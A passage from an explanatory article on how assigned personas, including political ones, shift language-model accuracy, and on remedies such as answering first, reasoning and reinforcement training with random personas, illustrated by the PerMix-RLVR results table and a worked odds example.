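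Many of the personas in the study had traits that should make no difference, such as the name Gustavo or a favourite colour. For each task, the study compared the model's accuracy without a persona to its accuracy with the worst-performing irrelevant persona. Before any remedy, irrelevant personas significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the trait. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

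Answering first, adding a prompt that said attributes irrelevant to the task should not influence the answer, and combining the two reduced the problem only for the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On smaller models, these remedies tended to lower accuracy. A model has to be capable enough to keep a correct answer when told to revise it.

The remedy also weakened differences that the researchers wanted to keep. They expected a persona with a graduate education to outscore an uneducated one, and measured how well the personas' actual ranking matched the expected one. The match often got worse when the model answered first, even in the largest models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that this first answer kept personas from doing badly when they were supposed to.

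None of these personas was political. A researcher could test political personas on the handgun table by recording both answers and counting how often the persona changed a correct one. If it did so mainly when the figures contradicted its party's position, answering first would not have protected the judgment from the persona.

### Longer reasoning and training

Asking models to reason more has not reliably reduced the effect of an assigned identity. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, chain of thought did not consistently change partisan bias. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that reasoning made no significant difference to how well two Qwen models predicted votes. For two Llama models, reasoning helped more when the prompt listed a politician's attributes than when it used text from Wikipedia. This study measured how well predictions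 matched real politicians' votes, so an improvement would not show that reasoning removes partisan errors.

Training can make a model less sensitive to personas. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. They added a randomly chosen persona to each training problem, so the model earned the same reward for a correct answer whatever the persona.

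Their mathematical account shows why this should bring personas closer together. Under ideal training, the odds of a correct answer with a given persona change as follows:

odds after training = e^(1/β) × odds before training

β sets how strongly the training penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, and a smaller β allows more change. Suppose the multiplier is 10, and the model is right 60 per cent of the time with one persona and 30 per cent with another. The odds rise from 3:2 to 15:1 and from 3:7 to 30:7, so accuracy rises to 94 and 81 per cent. The weaker persona used to be half as accurate as the stronger one, and is now about 86 per cent as accurate.

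Oh and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and tested them on harder problems, with 16 personas not used in training. The last column is a separate score for how consistently the model stayed in character.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked solutions, with personas | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 2.88 |
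| Rewards, no personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| Rewards, with personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Training models to imitate worked solutions almost removed the difference in performance between personas, but mostly by making the best personas perform worse. Training with rewards but no personas raised accuracy and slightly weakened role-play. Training with both rewards and personas gave the best results for the worst persona, for the average across personas and for role-play. The benefit was much smaller on easy programming problems, where the worst persona's score rose only from 22.5 to 23.2 per cent and the best persona's stayed at about 30 per cent.

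The same method could use tables about gun control, because a program can check an answer against a table. It would be harder to apply to claims with no agreed answer to reward. It is also unclear whether training on mathematics would make a partisan persona read political evidence more fairly, because the gains barely carried over to programming.

### Accurate fact-checkers and realistic voters

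If a remedy reduced a Republican persona's congruence gap on tables from 24 points to 2, the persona would clearly be a better fact-checker. But a researcher simulating voters wants realistic errors, so the right target is closer to the 9 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found in people. The remedy would move the persona from 15 points above that figure to 7 points below it.

Some simulation prompts therefore do the opposite of reminding the model to be accurate. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a character, uses a prompt that includes the instruction "Allow irrationality" and a statement that the model is not giving an optimal answer. Such wording permits errors without making them realistic, so a model could respond with a caricature or with random mistakes that no real voter makes.

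Staying in character is also not enough to simulate a voter, because the model should reproduce the voter's errors as well as their voice. The model that Oh and colleagues trained with personas was better at both mathematics and role-play, but a model can talk like a small child and still solve an algebra problem. Training that rewards only correct answers discourages the errors that the simulation needs.

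A realistic voter persona should also respond as people do to a reminder to be accurate. Prior and colleagues found that such a reminder reduced the partisan gap in people's answers about the economy. A researcher could ask personas the same questions with and without the reminder, then compare both the original gap and the reduction with the human results. A persona would be unrealistic if it ignored the reminder or lost all its bias.

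The safest design for a fact-checker is to have a model without a persona judge the claim. A second prompt could then have a political persona explain the verdict, without permission to change it, since readers may respond differently to corrections from their own side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tests how corrections from politically friendly and unfriendly chatbots affect trust in true and false information. Developers would still need to check the explanation, because a persona can call a claim false but leave out the evidence that makes the verdict convincing.
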